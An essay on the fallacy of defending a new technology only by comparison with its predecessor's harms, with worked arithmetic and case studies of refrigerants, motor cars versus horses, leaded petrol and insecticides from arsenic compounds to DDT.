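# Evaluating AI by the problems it replaces rather than the problems it creates

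## How the argument from the predecessor's harms works

People who defend a new technology often point to the harms of whatever it replaces. Early supporters of the motor car cited the manure that horses left in city streets, and supporters of driverless cars say that software does not drive drunk. The *predecessor* is whatever the new technology replaces, which may be another technology, a practice or a state of affairs. The comparison is often accurate but can still lead to a bad decision, because the new technology may cause harms that the predecessor never caused, spread much further, or hurt different people. Economists and risk analysts have worked on parts of this problem since at least the 1960s, mostly under other names.

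A recent example concerns electricity. On 20 February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave a public interview in New Delhi during an AI summit. *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that the interviewer brought up a claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several phone charges. Altman rejected the figure and complained that critics compare the energy for training a model with the energy a person needs to answer a single question. "But it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time.

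Some people mocked the remark, but Altman's comparison was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot of energy, too* (2026), he wanted to compare the energy an already trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a person uses to answer it. He thought AI had "probably" caught up on that measure. He also conceded that it was fair to worry about AI's energy use "not per query, but in total", and said the world had to move quickly to nuclear, wind and solar power.

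The claim about single answers is plausible. In a June 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. A human body at rest uses very roughly 100 watts, so it would use that much energy in about 12 seconds, and few people answer a hard question that quickly. The 0.34 watt-hour figure is OpenAI's own, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* that it predates GPT-5 and that some requests use far more energy than others.

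Data centres of all kinds use about 415 terawatt-hours a year, around 1.5% of the world's electricity. TechSpot cites an International Energy Agency projection of about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI behind much of the growth. People who use ChatGPT still need the food energy in Altman's comparison, so the chatbot's electricity adds to total energy use unless its answer saves energy elsewhere, such as by saving an hour at an office computer.

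### The premises and the arithmetic

Stripped of its subject, the argument runs like this:

1. The predecessor causes a certain harm.
2. The new technology causes less of that harm each time someone uses it.
3. People will use the new technology in place of the predecessor.
4. Therefore the new technology will reduce harm.

Altman did not assert the last line, since he granted the point about total consumption. Many people who argue this way do assert it, but it does not follow from the other three lines.

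One gap in the argument is that its second premise covers only *shared harms*, the kinds that both the predecessor and the new technology cause, so that the two can be compared on them. It leaves out *new harms*, the kinds that the new technology causes and the predecessor did not. Another gap is that the word "replace" can overstate *displacement*, the amount of the predecessor's use that actually stops because of the new technology. Displacement may be much smaller than the new technology's own use. Both gaps depend on the choice of *baseline*, the situation against which someone measures a new technology's harms. The argument uses the predecessor as its baseline, usually without any discussion of whether that is the right choice.

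A simple formula with invented numbers puts these pieces together:

net change in harm = N(s + u) − D × h

N is the amount of use of the new technology, s is its shared harm per use, and u is its new harm per use. D is displacement, and h is the predecessor's harm per use. If h is 10, s is 2 and u is 1, the shared harm per use has fallen by 80%, which is the number a defender would quote.

| Use of the new technology (N) | Old use that stops (D) | Harm added | Harm avoided | Net change |
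|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | −700 |
| 500 | 100 | 1,500 | 1,000 | +500 |
| 100 | 20 | 300 | 200 | +100 |

The 80% figure is true in all three rows, but the change in harm differs. If every new use replaces an old one, harm falls by 700. If the new technology is so cheap or pleasant that people use it five times as much, harm rises by 500. If use does not grow but most people keep the old technology alongside the new one, harm rises by 100.

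Growth alone would not have raised the total in the middle row. Without the new harm, 500 uses at 2 each come to 1,000, exactly the harm that displacement prevents, so the increase of 500 comes entirely from the new harm. In general, the new technology does more harm than it prevents when N is more than h/(s + u) times D, which in this example is three and a third times D.

A technology may still be worth having even if it increases harm. The 400 extra uses presumably did some good too, which should be counted separately and weighed against the extra harm. A defender makes a mistake by counting the benefits of all 500 uses but the harms of only 100.

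### Four generations of refrigerants

Refrigerants are the fluids that carry heat out of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. Engineers have changed them several times over the past century, each time to get rid of a harm. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* (McLinden and Huber, 2020) covers this history in detail.

The first household refrigerators of the 1920s ran on sulphur dioxide, ammonia, methyl chloride or methyl formate. All four are toxic and most are flammable, so a leak could poison or burn the household. Safety standards were low enough that in 1922 a seller could advertise propane as the "odorless safety refrigerant", apparently because it was flammable but not very poisonous.

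Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, told the chemist Thomas Midgley that the industry needed a better refrigerant. It had to boil between 0 and −40 °C and be stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. Midgley and two colleagues, Albert Henne and Robert MacNeary, worked through the periodic table, struck out the elements whose compounds were toxic, unstable or not volatile enough, and arrived at chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Midgley and Henne published the work in 1930. At a chemists' meeting that year, Midgley breathed in one of the gases and put out a candle with it. That gas, known as R-12, went into commercial production in 1931 and proved as non-toxic and non-flammable as the demonstration suggested.

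The stability that Kettering wanted turned out to be the problem, because it also kept the gases from breaking down in the lower atmosphere. In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues found that nearly all the R-11 and R-12 that industry had ever produced was still in the air, and judged that it posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978 but kept using them for cooling. Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. The treaty at first required only a 50% cut in the most common CFCs, but later amendments required a complete phase-out.

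By then the use of CFCs had spread far beyond refrigerators, to spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents. These uses did not replace sulphur dioxide in refrigerators, so they prevented no poisonings in kitchens, but they added chlorine to the stratosphere. CFCs also did not fully replace the older refrigerants, since breweries and cold stores kept using ammonia.

The next generation, the hydrofluorocarbons or HFCs, does not deplete ozone. HFCs warm the climate, but CFCs warm it more strongly, so the common summary that HFCs traded ozone loss for global warming is not quite right. Over a century, a kilogram of R-12 causes as much warming as 10,200 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The figure for R-134a, which replaced it in car air conditioners, is 1,300 kilograms, or 87% less. Warming from HFCs still became a serious problem because people kept using more of them. McLinden and Huber cite an estimate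 that, without controls, HFCs would add 0.28 to 0.52 °C to global temperatures by 2100.

The baseline for judging HFCs had also changed. In 1987 the obvious comparison was with CFCs, and HFCs were a large improvement on them. Once CFCs were being phased out, the useful comparison was with fluids that hardly warm the climate. In 2016 governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which calls for an eventual 85% cut in HFCs.

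Their main successors are the hydrofluoroolefins, or HFOs, which break down in the air within days or weeks, too soon to cause much warming. One of them, R-1234yf, is now replacing R-134a in cars. It turns almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain washes into soil and water, whereas only 7 to 20% of R-134a does. Holland, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *TFA Generation and Deposition over Europe May Currently See a Greater Influence*, modeled both gases in the atmosphere using emissions for 2023. The world emitted 22 times as much R-134a as R-1234yf, but R-1234yf already produced 26 to 75% as much TFA worldwide and was the larger source over Europe.

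TFA hardly breaks down in nature. Arp, Gredelj and colleagues (2024), in *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)*, compared measurements from before and after 2010 and found that TFA levels had risen more than tenfold in rain, rivers, groundwater, drinking water, soil and plants. Pesticides and factories contribute, though in Germany refrigerants and foam-blowing gases are the largest source anyone has quantified. Reverse osmosis is the most effective way to remove TFA from water, but it is expensive and typically loses half the water.

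Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Holland and colleagues see little evidence that TFA is toxic at current environmental levels, while Arp and colleagues consider it a planetary-scale threat. European regulators have become more cautious. In June 2026 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction, according to Terra Daily's *EU agency says 'forever chemical' TFA toxic for human reproduction* (2026). In July the EU's food safety agency cut the acceptable daily intake by a factor of about 3.5, to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to The Straits Times' *EU watchdog reduces safe level of exposure to ‘forever chemical’ TFA* (2026). For a 70-kilogram adult, that is about 1 milligram a day. Two litres from the most contaminated German drinking-water source that Arp and colleagues mention would contain about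 0.025 milligrams, which is far below the limit today, although food adds to the dose. The main worry is that the level keeps rising and nobody has a practical way to bring it down.

The earlier switches were not mistakes. Kitchens became safer, and the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer and, by one estimate, also delayed climate change by 7 to 12 years. But each time, knowing that the replacement addressed the old harm gave engineers little information about the next one.

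### Six questions to ask of a comparison

The arithmetic and the refrigerants suggest six things to ask when someone defends a technology by its predecessor's harms:

1. Which kinds of harm does the comparison count?
2. How far will use grow beyond the predecessor's?
3. Who is hurt now, and who was hurt before?
4. Which baseline does the comparison use, and is it still the right one?
5. Does the old harm really fall?
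6. Can people undo the choice if it turns out badly?

The formula deals directly with some of these, since new harm, growth and displacement each have a variable, but it helps much less with the others. It adds everybody's harm into one sum, so a technology that spares a thousand rich people and injures nine hundred poor ones counts as an improvement. It also treats a sulphur dioxide leak, which ends once someone airs the room, the same as an acid that stays in the groundwater for generations.

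### Trade-offs between risks

The question of who is hurt has the longest literature, and much of it goes back to *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The book is about regulation, but its framework also applies to new technologies. A government acts against a *target risk*, and the action creates *countervailing risks*. When a new technology is the remedy, the target risk is the predecessor's harm. Graham and Wiener sorted the results by whether the countervailing risk is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

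| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | risk offset | risk transfer |
| Different kind of harm | risk substitution | risk transformation |

American fuel-economy rules, one of the book's cases, show two of these. Efficient cars cost less to run, so people drive them more and burn part of the petrol the rules were meant to save, which is an offset. Manufacturers also met the rules by making smaller cars, and their occupants faced a higher risk of dying in a crash, which is a substitution.

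The airbag is the clearest example of risk transfer. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites official American figures from 1997 showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The ratio of about five to one favours the airbag, but it does not show that the dead were children. CFCs are an example of risk transformation. The danger moved from households with a leaking refrigerator to everyone under a thinner ozone layer, including people who had never owned a refrigerator, and changed from poisoning to ultraviolet exposure.

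A broader sense of *risk transfer* is more useful for judging technologies. It covers any fall in risk for some people that comes with a rise for others, whether or not the harm is of the same kind, and so includes the whole right-hand column of the table.

Graham and Wiener argue that capable people overlook such risks mainly because the people who will bear them often have no part in the decision, a situation they call the "omitted voice". This happens most easily when the new risk is spread thinly over many people or falls outside the decision-maker's mandate. Kettering's requirements fit this explanation well. They came from a company that sold refrigerators to households, and they covered what could go wrong in a house.

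Wiener is careful not to argue against all change. He thinks three decades of American risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm, and he warns that some alleged trade-offs are exaggerated. He wants decision-makers to aim for the largest net reduction in risk, and to look for "risk-superior" options that lower both the original risk and the risk added by the intervention, such as an airbag that adjusts to the passenger's size. In *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), a review of the book, Esty found the diagnosis convincing but the remedy weak, because telling officials to "treat the 'whole patient'" was too abstract to be of much use. That criticism is fair, and it applies to any list of questions that lacks specific numbers and names.

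### The opposite error

A critic of a new technology can also choose a bad baseline. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) criticized economists who found a flaw in a market and concluded that the government should step in, without asking how well the government would do. Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach" because it compares a real, imperfect arrangement with an ideal one, and argued for comparing real arrangements with each other instead. In the same passage, reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), Demsetz lists three fallacies common to this approach. "The grass is always greener" is the assumption that the alternative must work because the present arrangement does not. The "free lunch" is the assumption that the alternative costs nothing, and "the people could be different" is the hope that everyone will behave better under it.

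Applying the nirvana approach to refrigerants would have meant rejecting R-12 in 1931 because it was not perfect, and leaving sulphur dioxide in people's kitchens. People easily stop noticing harms that already exist, and a critic who counts only the new technology's harms is in effect treating the predecessor's as zero.

The rule is harder to follow than to state. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) accuses Demsetz of breaking it in a well-known paper on property rights, published two years before Demsetz stated the rule. According to Cole, the paper claimed to compare institutions but examined only one.

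Demsetz's rule also helps defenders of new technology less than they might expect. It requires a comparison with real alternatives, and the predecessor is only one of those, often the worst. Someone who defends R-1234yf by comparing it only with R-134a has left out propane, ammonia and carbon dioxide, which McLinden and Huber describe as back in use in equipment from household refrigerators to industrial plants. These alternatives have drawbacks (propane is flammable), but they are on the market.

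*Absolute risk* is the total risk that a system poses, regardless of what else exists. *Marginal risk* is the difference between the risk with a system and the risk at a stated baseline; some AI companies now use it in their safety policies. In the first row of the invented example, the new technology's absolute risk is 300. Its marginal risk is −700 if the baseline is a world that still uses the predecessor, and +300 if the baseline is a world that has already abandoned it. The technology causes the same injuries in both cases. The marginal risk of HFCs changed from negative to positive in roughly this way between 1987 and 2016.

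Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety case may include a *comparative argument* that the system is no worse than a named alternative. In 1930, Midgley could have written a sound comparative argument that R-12 posed no greater risk of poisoning or fire than sulphur dioxide, and he would have had no reason to mention ozone.

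## Cars in place of horses

The motor car is the best-known case of a technology that people welcomed because of the harm its predecessor did. Its early supporters were right about the harm horses did and that the car would clear manure off the streets, but road crashes now kill more than a million people a year.

### What horses did to cities

American cities had 3 to 3.5 million horses in 1900. The historian Joel Tarr collected figures on them for *Urban Pollution*, a 1971 article in American Heritage. A city horse produced 15 to 30 pounds of manure a day. Health officials in Rochester, New York, calculated that the city's 15,000 horses produced enough in a year to cover an acre 175 feet deep and breed 16 billion flies. The manure turned to muck in wet weather and dried into dust that blew into houses and people's faces.

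According to *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007), New York and Brooklyn had at least 150,000 horses in 1880, which produced between three and four million pounds of manure a day. Farmers had once paid for it as fertiliser, but by the end of the century there was so much that stable owners had to pay carters to take it away. Stabling was also expensive, so owners found it cheaper to work a few horses to death than to keep more in decent condition. A streetcar horse had a life expectancy of barely two years. New York removed nearly 15,000 dead horses from its streets in 1880. A carcass weighed about 1,300 pounds, so street cleaners often let it rot until they could saw it up.

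Flies were probably the worst danger to health, because they carried typhoid and infant diarrhoea from filth to food. It is hard to say how many people they killed. In 1908 the magazine writer Harold Bolce blamed dust, mostly from horse manure, for 20,000 deaths a year in New York. That would have been roughly a quarter of all deaths in the city, and sewage and bad milk also spread some of the same diseases. Accidental deaths are easier to count. Horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in New York in 1900, by bolting, kicking, trampling or overturning.

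One famous piece of evidence appears to be false. Morris, like many other writers, reports that *The Times* of London forecast in 1894 that nine feet of manure would cover the city's streets by 1950. He adds that an 1898 planning conference in New York broke up early because delegates could see no solution. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020) traces the popular version to a 2004 essay by the historian Stephen Davies, and notes that nobody has produced the newspaper article, its author's name or the minutes of the conference. *The Times* disowned the forecast in 2018. The design podcast 99% Invisible removed the story from its account, *The Big Crapple*, and added a note that some details were unsubstantiated.

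George Waring, an engineer, reorganised New York's street cleaning in the 1890s with great success, and cities across the country copied him. The legend matters because it leaves this out and makes cities look helpless until the car arrived.

### What people expected of the car

Enthusiasts mostly described the car in terms of the horse's problems it would remove. *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, an American newspaper article from August 1899, predicted that removing horses would "practically solve the problem of street-cleaning". It also predicted that vehicles would "dart noiselessly" over smooth asphalt and that city people would no longer need to go to the country for quiet. Another 1899 newspaper, reprinted in Click Americana's *Cars from the 1900s*, praised the car's ability to wriggle through crowded streets. A writer quoted by Tarr in American Heritage calculated that a good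 motor truck did two and a half times a horse's work while causing a quarter of the congestion.

As promised, streets became cleaner and had fewer flies. Moving goods also became cheaper. The harm from horses fell because motor vehicles replaced almost all of them. By 1912, traffic counts in New York showed more cars than horses, and in the 1920s trucks replaced most of the remaining horse carts.

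Cars did not make streets quiet or uncrowded. Motor vehicles are now the main source of noise in cities. *Car harm* (Miner, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on the damage that cars do, cites an estimate that road noise causes 10,100 premature deaths a year in 32 European countries.

The forecasters of 1899 were partly imagining electric cars. The August article reported a contract for 4,200 electric vehicles and predicted that electric cars would displace every other kind, with drivers recharging them from coin-operated sockets in the street. Electric cars would have been quieter than petrol cars at low speed and had no exhaust. Petrol cars became the standard instead, and the good reputation passed to them.

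### Deaths per mile and deaths in total

Morris argues that horses were also deadlier than cars, and offers two comparisons. One is between the 200 people killed by horses in New York in 1900 and the 344 killed by cars there in 2003, from which Morris concludes that the death rate per resident was roughly 75% higher in the horse era. With census populations of about 3.4 million and 8 million, the rate was closer to 40% higher. New York also makes cars look safer than they are elsewhere in the country, since so many of its residents take the subway. Across the United States, motor vehicles killed 39,254 people in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). That is about 11.5 deaths per 100,000 people, roughly twice the rate at which horses killed New Yorkers in 1900.

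The other comparison is between horse-drawn vehicles in Chicago in 1916, which killed 16.9 people per 10,000 vehicles, and the city's cars in 1997, whose rate was nearly seven times lower. In 1916, motor vehicles killed 21.5 people per 10,000 vehicles nationally, so cars were then somewhat more dangerous by this measure. They may still have been safer per mile. A Chicago wagon would have had to cover about 5,600 miles a year, or 18 miles every working day, to match the car's death rate per mile, and many horses probably covered less. The sevenfold advantage came only after another eighty years of improvements in cars, roads and driving.

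The same American table shows how far apart the rate and the total can move:

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 3.6 | 44.7 | 1,599 |
| 1930 | 206 | 15.1 | 31,204 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 4.4 | 55,600 |
| 2024 | 3,294 | 1.2 | 39,254 |

Between 1910 and 2024 the death rate per mile fell by 97%, but driving grew about 920-fold, so deaths still rose to nearly 25 times their earlier number. As the accounting formula shows, growth in use can outweigh a lower death rate, but it did not do so throughout the period. Deaths peaked in 1972 and have fallen since, even though Americans now drive more than two and a half times as far as they did then.

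The fall has continued. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates 36,640 deaths for 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts deaths in the first quarter of 2026 at 7,770, about 4.3% fewer than a year earlier. Developers of driverless cars now compare their software with this record of human drivers.

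Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). The 21% is the fall in the death rate since 2011, a period in which the world added more than a billion motor vehicles. The number of deaths fell by only 9%, as the road-safety charity iRAP reports in *WHO new data*. A separate study, the Global Burden of Disease, gives a higher total of 1.34 million deaths for 2023 (Adhiambo, 2026, *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually*).

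Averages also don't show who dies. Poor and middle-income countries have about 60% of the world's vehicles but 92% of its road deaths, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), and more than half of the dead are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The Global Burden of Disease researchers found that the global road death rate had fallen by more than 30% since 1990, but *Rich countries have cut road deaths by more than 30%* (Stobbe, 2026) notes that lower-income countries saw little of the improvement.

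### The fight over the streets

In 1900 city streets were mainly for pedestrians, horse-drawn vehicles and streetcars, and children played in them. *Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) describes how Americans came to think of streets as roads for cars, which many had at first regarded as intruders. American road deaths rose from 12,155 in 1920 to 31,204 in 1930, and critics wrote of "death cars" and "the modern Moloch", after the god to whom worshippers were said to sacrifice children.

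Parents tended to assume that when a car hit a child, the child was innocent and the motorist guilty. Traffic engineers complained that private cars took up too much street for the number of people they carried. Both complaints were reasons to restrict cars. In the mid-1920s car clubs, dealers and manufacturers, who had begun to call themselves "motordom", stopped trying to meet these objections and challenged the old idea of what a street was for. They attacked low speed limits as an offence against freedom. People who crossed the road as they always had were now called "jaywalkers". By 1930 the American Automobile Association had replaced local safety councils as the leader in teaching road safety to schoolchildren.

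By then most people agreed that streets were chiefly for motor traffic. Norton thinks the car's reputation in cities had improved more because others had come to share the blame for deaths than because cars were killing fewer people.

Death statistics leave out part of this change. A child who is no longer allowed to play in the street is in less danger from cars, but the loss of that freedom is a new harm. Miner and colleagues report that the share of children in the United States who walk or cycle to school fell from about 48% in the 1970s to 10.7% in 2017. They give traffic danger as one reason for similar declines in several countries. Some of the improvement in road deaths may therefore have come from people avoiding traffic.

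### Exhaust, carbon dioxide and a global total

Petrol engines replaced manure dust with gases and fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. The pollution was hard to notice while cars were few. By the time Tarr was writing, smog in Los Angeles and New York had made it obvious. He called the car's early advocates "extremely shortsighted" for assuming that cars would bring no health problems.

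Carbon dioxide took longer still to become a public concern. Morris points out that horses warm the climate too, because their manure gives off methane. But methane breaks down within about a decade, and its carbon came from the air when the horse's hay grew. Burning petrol releases carbon that had been underground for millions of years, and much of the resulting carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Motor vehicles now burn about half the oil the world uses.

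Miner and colleagues tried to add up the deaths. They estimate that motor traffic kills 1.67 million people a year, or one in every 34 people who die, and that it has killed 60 to 80 million since the invention of the car. The total has three parts:

| Cause | Deaths in 2019 (millions) | Deaths since the car's invention (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1.30 | 54–69 |
| Air pollution from traffic | 0.25 | 6.3–9 |
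| Lead from vehicles | 0.12 | 0.9–5.7 |

The researchers estimated crash deaths by combining Global Burden of Disease data with figures from the WHO and other bodies. Patchy records for the twentieth century account for most of the uncertainty in the long-run total. Nobody can directly count deaths from air pollution and lead, so the researchers relied on published estimates.

The figures cover trucks, buses and motorcycles as well as cars. The researchers call them conservative because they exclude deaths from noise and lack of exercise. The researchers also deliberately left out the benefits of driving, and they subtracted nothing for the deaths that horses would have caused. The review therefore measures the absolute risk of motor traffic. It cannot show whether the world is better or worse off than it would have been without cars, and the researchers do not claim that it can.

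### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a smaller example of the same mistake. Early car engines suffered from knock, which happens when some of the fuel in the cylinder explodes at the wrong moment. Knock wastes power and can wreck the engine. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, who later developed CFCs, was working for Charles Kettering at General Motors when he found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped it. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

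Defenders of leaded gasoline compared it with the engine knock it prevented. They were right that without knock, manufacturers could build engines with higher compression, which went further on each gallon at a time when many Americans feared that oil would run out. But doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after breathing tetraethyl lead fumes at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey.

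The Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, called a conference in May 1925. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, and Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhausts would slowly poison the public. The industry replied that nobody had shown such harm, and suspended sales while a committee investigated. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. The committee had only a few months to look for the effects of a poison that builds up over years, and it said that longer experience might change its answer.

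Knocking engines were also the wrong baseline for judging leaded petrol, because lead was not the only way to prevent knock. Midgley and Kettering had tested blends of petrol and ethanol and knew that these worked too. But ethanol cost more, and each gallon of fuel needed much more of it. General Motors also had a commercial reason to prefer lead, since it held patents on leaded petrol, while any distillery could make alcohol. A fair comparison in 1925 would have weighed the money saved by using lead instead of ethanol against the harm from lead.

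Some drivers used leaded petrol until 2021. Where it was sold, it produced 80 to 90% of the lead in city air. Miner and colleagues attribute about 120,000 deaths a year to lead from vehicles, a figure that also includes lead from car batteries and paint because the sources are hard to separate. Lead also harms children's brains at doses far too low to kill them. The lead that settled on roadside soil is still there, and passing traffic stirs it back into the air.

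### Whether the horse was the right baseline

Electric trams and cable cars were already replacing horses in passenger transport before most people had seen a car. According to a June 1899 report reprinted by Scientific American, horses pulled every street railway car in New York at the start of 1893. Six years later, horse cars covered only about a third of the distance traveled on the street railways, and electric trams and cable cars covered the rest. The change happened because electric trams were cheaper, at 10 cents a mile compared with 18 cents for horse cars. By 1902, according to a history of the fire horse published by Microsoft, 97% of America's streetcar track was electrified. The country had only about 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900.

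A city resident choosing how to get to work in 1910 was therefore often choosing between a car and a tram, a bicycle or a walk. None of these left manure on the street, so the car's best-known advantage over the horse mattered little. The car was faster from door to door and could go where there were no rails, but it produced exhaust, took up space and hit people. Trams also hit people and kept to fixed routes, but they moved far more people for each yard of street.

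Horses kept delivering freight such as coal and milk until motor trucks took over in the 1920s, because trams could not reach every house. The harms horses caused are therefore a much stronger argument for the truck than for the private car, although people usually cite them in favor of the car.

Cities could also have allowed cars on stricter terms, with low speed limits and priority for pedestrians, as many people wanted in the 1920s. Instead, American cities rebuilt their streets for cars while most city families still did not own one. Norton argues that this made every other way of getting around worse, so people who later chose to drive often had few alternatives.

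Defenders of the car reply that its benefits were enormous. Morris accepts that cars may do more total harm than horses did, but attributes this to the huge growth in travel, which people wanted. Cars connected farms and small towns to hospitals and shops, and let many disabled people travel who otherwise could not have. The Microsoft history cites an estimate that the car created 6.9 million more American jobs than it destroyed between 1910 and 1950. Cities full of horses were also filthy and dangerous, and few people would want to go back to them.

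That is a good reason not to go back to horses, but it is a weaker defence of how cars spread, because the benefits did not require many of the deaths. Europe has far more cars per person than Africa, yet Miner and colleagues report that it has the lowest rate of road deaths per person of any region and Africa the highest.

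## Pesticides from lead arsenate to DDT and its successors

American apple growers were already spraying their trees with lead arsenate when leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. It was one of several arsenic compounds that farmers relied on until DDT largely replaced them in the 1940s. DDT spared farm families exposure to arsenic and helped to stop epidemics of typhus and malaria, but it also built up in wildlife and brought several American birds of prey close to extinction. Farmers have changed their main insecticides at least twice since then, and those changes moved much of the harm to different people or animals.

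### Arsenic on the farm

The first widely used insecticide was Paris green, a powder made from copper and arsenic. Casida (2012), in *The Greening of Pesticide–Environment Interactions*, puts its arsenic content at 43% and American use at about 4 million pounds a year. Farmers used it from 1865 until the 1940s against potato beetles, cotton pests and mosquito larvae. Farmers began using lead arsenate in the 1890s, and it became the standard spray for apples because it stuck to the leaves and burned them less than Paris green. Cotton growers mostly used calcium arsenate. By the 1930s Americans were using tens of millions of pounds of the two arsenates a year.

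People who worked with arsenic powders breathed them in. The Roots of Progress' *Pesticides and old lace*, a blog post on the history of technology, quotes farmers' memories from Stephen Yafa's history of cotton. Nate Shaw shook poison from a sack as he walked the rows, and it got into his lungs despite his mask. Marshall Grant, who as a boy pulled a mule duster through the fields, learned to wear long trousers and shower day and night. Newspapers reported that farm children who forgot to wash became violently ill and sometimes died. Rain carried the powder into streams, and after a few years most of the rabbits and other small game were gone. Recollections and newspaper stories cannot establish how many people arsenic killed.

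Lead arsenate also reached people who didn't live or work on farms. In the 1920s British inspectors found American apples with more arsenic than Britain's limit of a hundredth of a grain per pound (about 1.4 parts per million), and American officials began pressing growers to wash their fruit. Lead and arsenic are elements, so they don't break down in soil. Many former orchards still contain both, and some now have houses on them.

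The blog post concludes that DDT was a major advance on what came before, which is fair for the 1940s, but it does not weigh DDT's later effects.

### Why DDT looked safe

In 1935 the Swiss dye company Geigy asked a team under the chemist Paul Müller to find a way to mothproof wool. Invention & Technology's *The Short-lived Miracle Of DDT* describes how the team came upon DDT, a compound that a German student had made decades earlier and nobody had used. DDT killed insects on contact and kept killing them for weeks.

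A US government laboratory in Florida tested DDT in 1942 by taping a sleeve containing lice and a dose of the insecticide around a volunteer's arm. The staff added fresh lice whenever the old ones died, and stopped when the lice survived. The best earlier product, a plant extract called pyrethrum, had lasted eight days. DDT lasted nearly three weeks, had no smell and did not seem to irritate the skin.

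Toxicologists compare fast-acting poisons by their LD50, the single dose that kills half of a group of test animals. A lower figure means a stronger poison. These are rough values for rats that swallow the substance, since results vary with the animals' sex and with whatever the poison is mixed into:

| Insecticide | Type | Oral LD50 in rats (mg per kg of body weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris green | arsenic compound | about 20 |
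| Lead arsenate | arsenic compound | about 100 |
| DDT | organochlorine | about 115 |
| Parathion | organophosphate | about 4 to 13 |

DDT was much less poisonous than Paris green by this test, but hardly better than lead arsenate. Its advantage was larger in practice because very little of the dry powder gets through human skin, farmers needed fewer pounds of it per acre, and it left no lead or arsenic behind. Parathion, which came into use soon after DDT, passes through skin easily.

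DDT was highly effective against diseases spread by insects. Typhus, which body lice spread, broke out in Naples after Allied troops took the city in October 1943. Doctors found 25 cases that month, 42 in November and 60 in the first half of December, and the press reported that a quarter of the patients had died. A Rockefeller Foundation team set up stations where workers blew insecticide powder into people's clothes through the neck and sleeves. By the end of January they had treated 1.3 million people in and around the city, and by March there were only a few new cases a day. The workers used pyrethrum as well as DDT, so the decline was not due to DDT alone.

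Malaria was a bigger target. Allied forces sprayed houses and marshes in Italy with DDT, and later sprayed Pacific coasts from the air before troops landed. According to Invention & Technology, DDT had prevented an estimated 5 million malaria deaths worldwide by 1950. Müller won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine in 1948.

### Persistence, fat and the food chain

An LD50 test gives an animal one dose and lasts a couple of weeks, so it cannot detect the harm a chemical does by persisting. DDT causes this kind of harm in several steps.

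DDT breaks down very slowly. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *DDT* (1975), a review written for Congress, reports that half of the DDT in soil commonly takes ten years or more to disappear. Some of it evaporates or washes into rivers with the soil. Arsenic persists too, so persistence alone was not a new harm. But DDT hardly dissolves in water and dissolves readily in fat, so animals store it. A small fish eats many contaminated insects and keeps much of their DDT, a larger fish eats many small ones, and an eagle or osprey at the top of the food chain gets the most concentrated dose. DDT can build up this way without any of these animals eating enough in one meal to look poisoned.

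In birds, the worst damage comes from DDE, a substance that DDT turns into. EPA explains that DDE blocks the mechanism that pumps calcium into the eggshell as it forms. The shells come out thin, and parents crush them by sitting on them. Museum eggshells collected after DDT came into use in the 1940s are markedly thinner than earlier ones. Birds with more DDE in their eggs had thinner shells, and researchers reproduced the effect by feeding DDE to captive birds. No other chemical they tested thinned shells as much. DDT stored in fat can also kill adult birds directly. When a bird migrates or goes hungry, it burns the fat, and the DDT travels through the blood to the brain.

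Meanwhile, insects became resistant. A few in any large population can survive the spray, and they leave the most offspring, so each spraying makes the next one less effective. Some resistance to DDT had appeared in 137 pest species by 1960.

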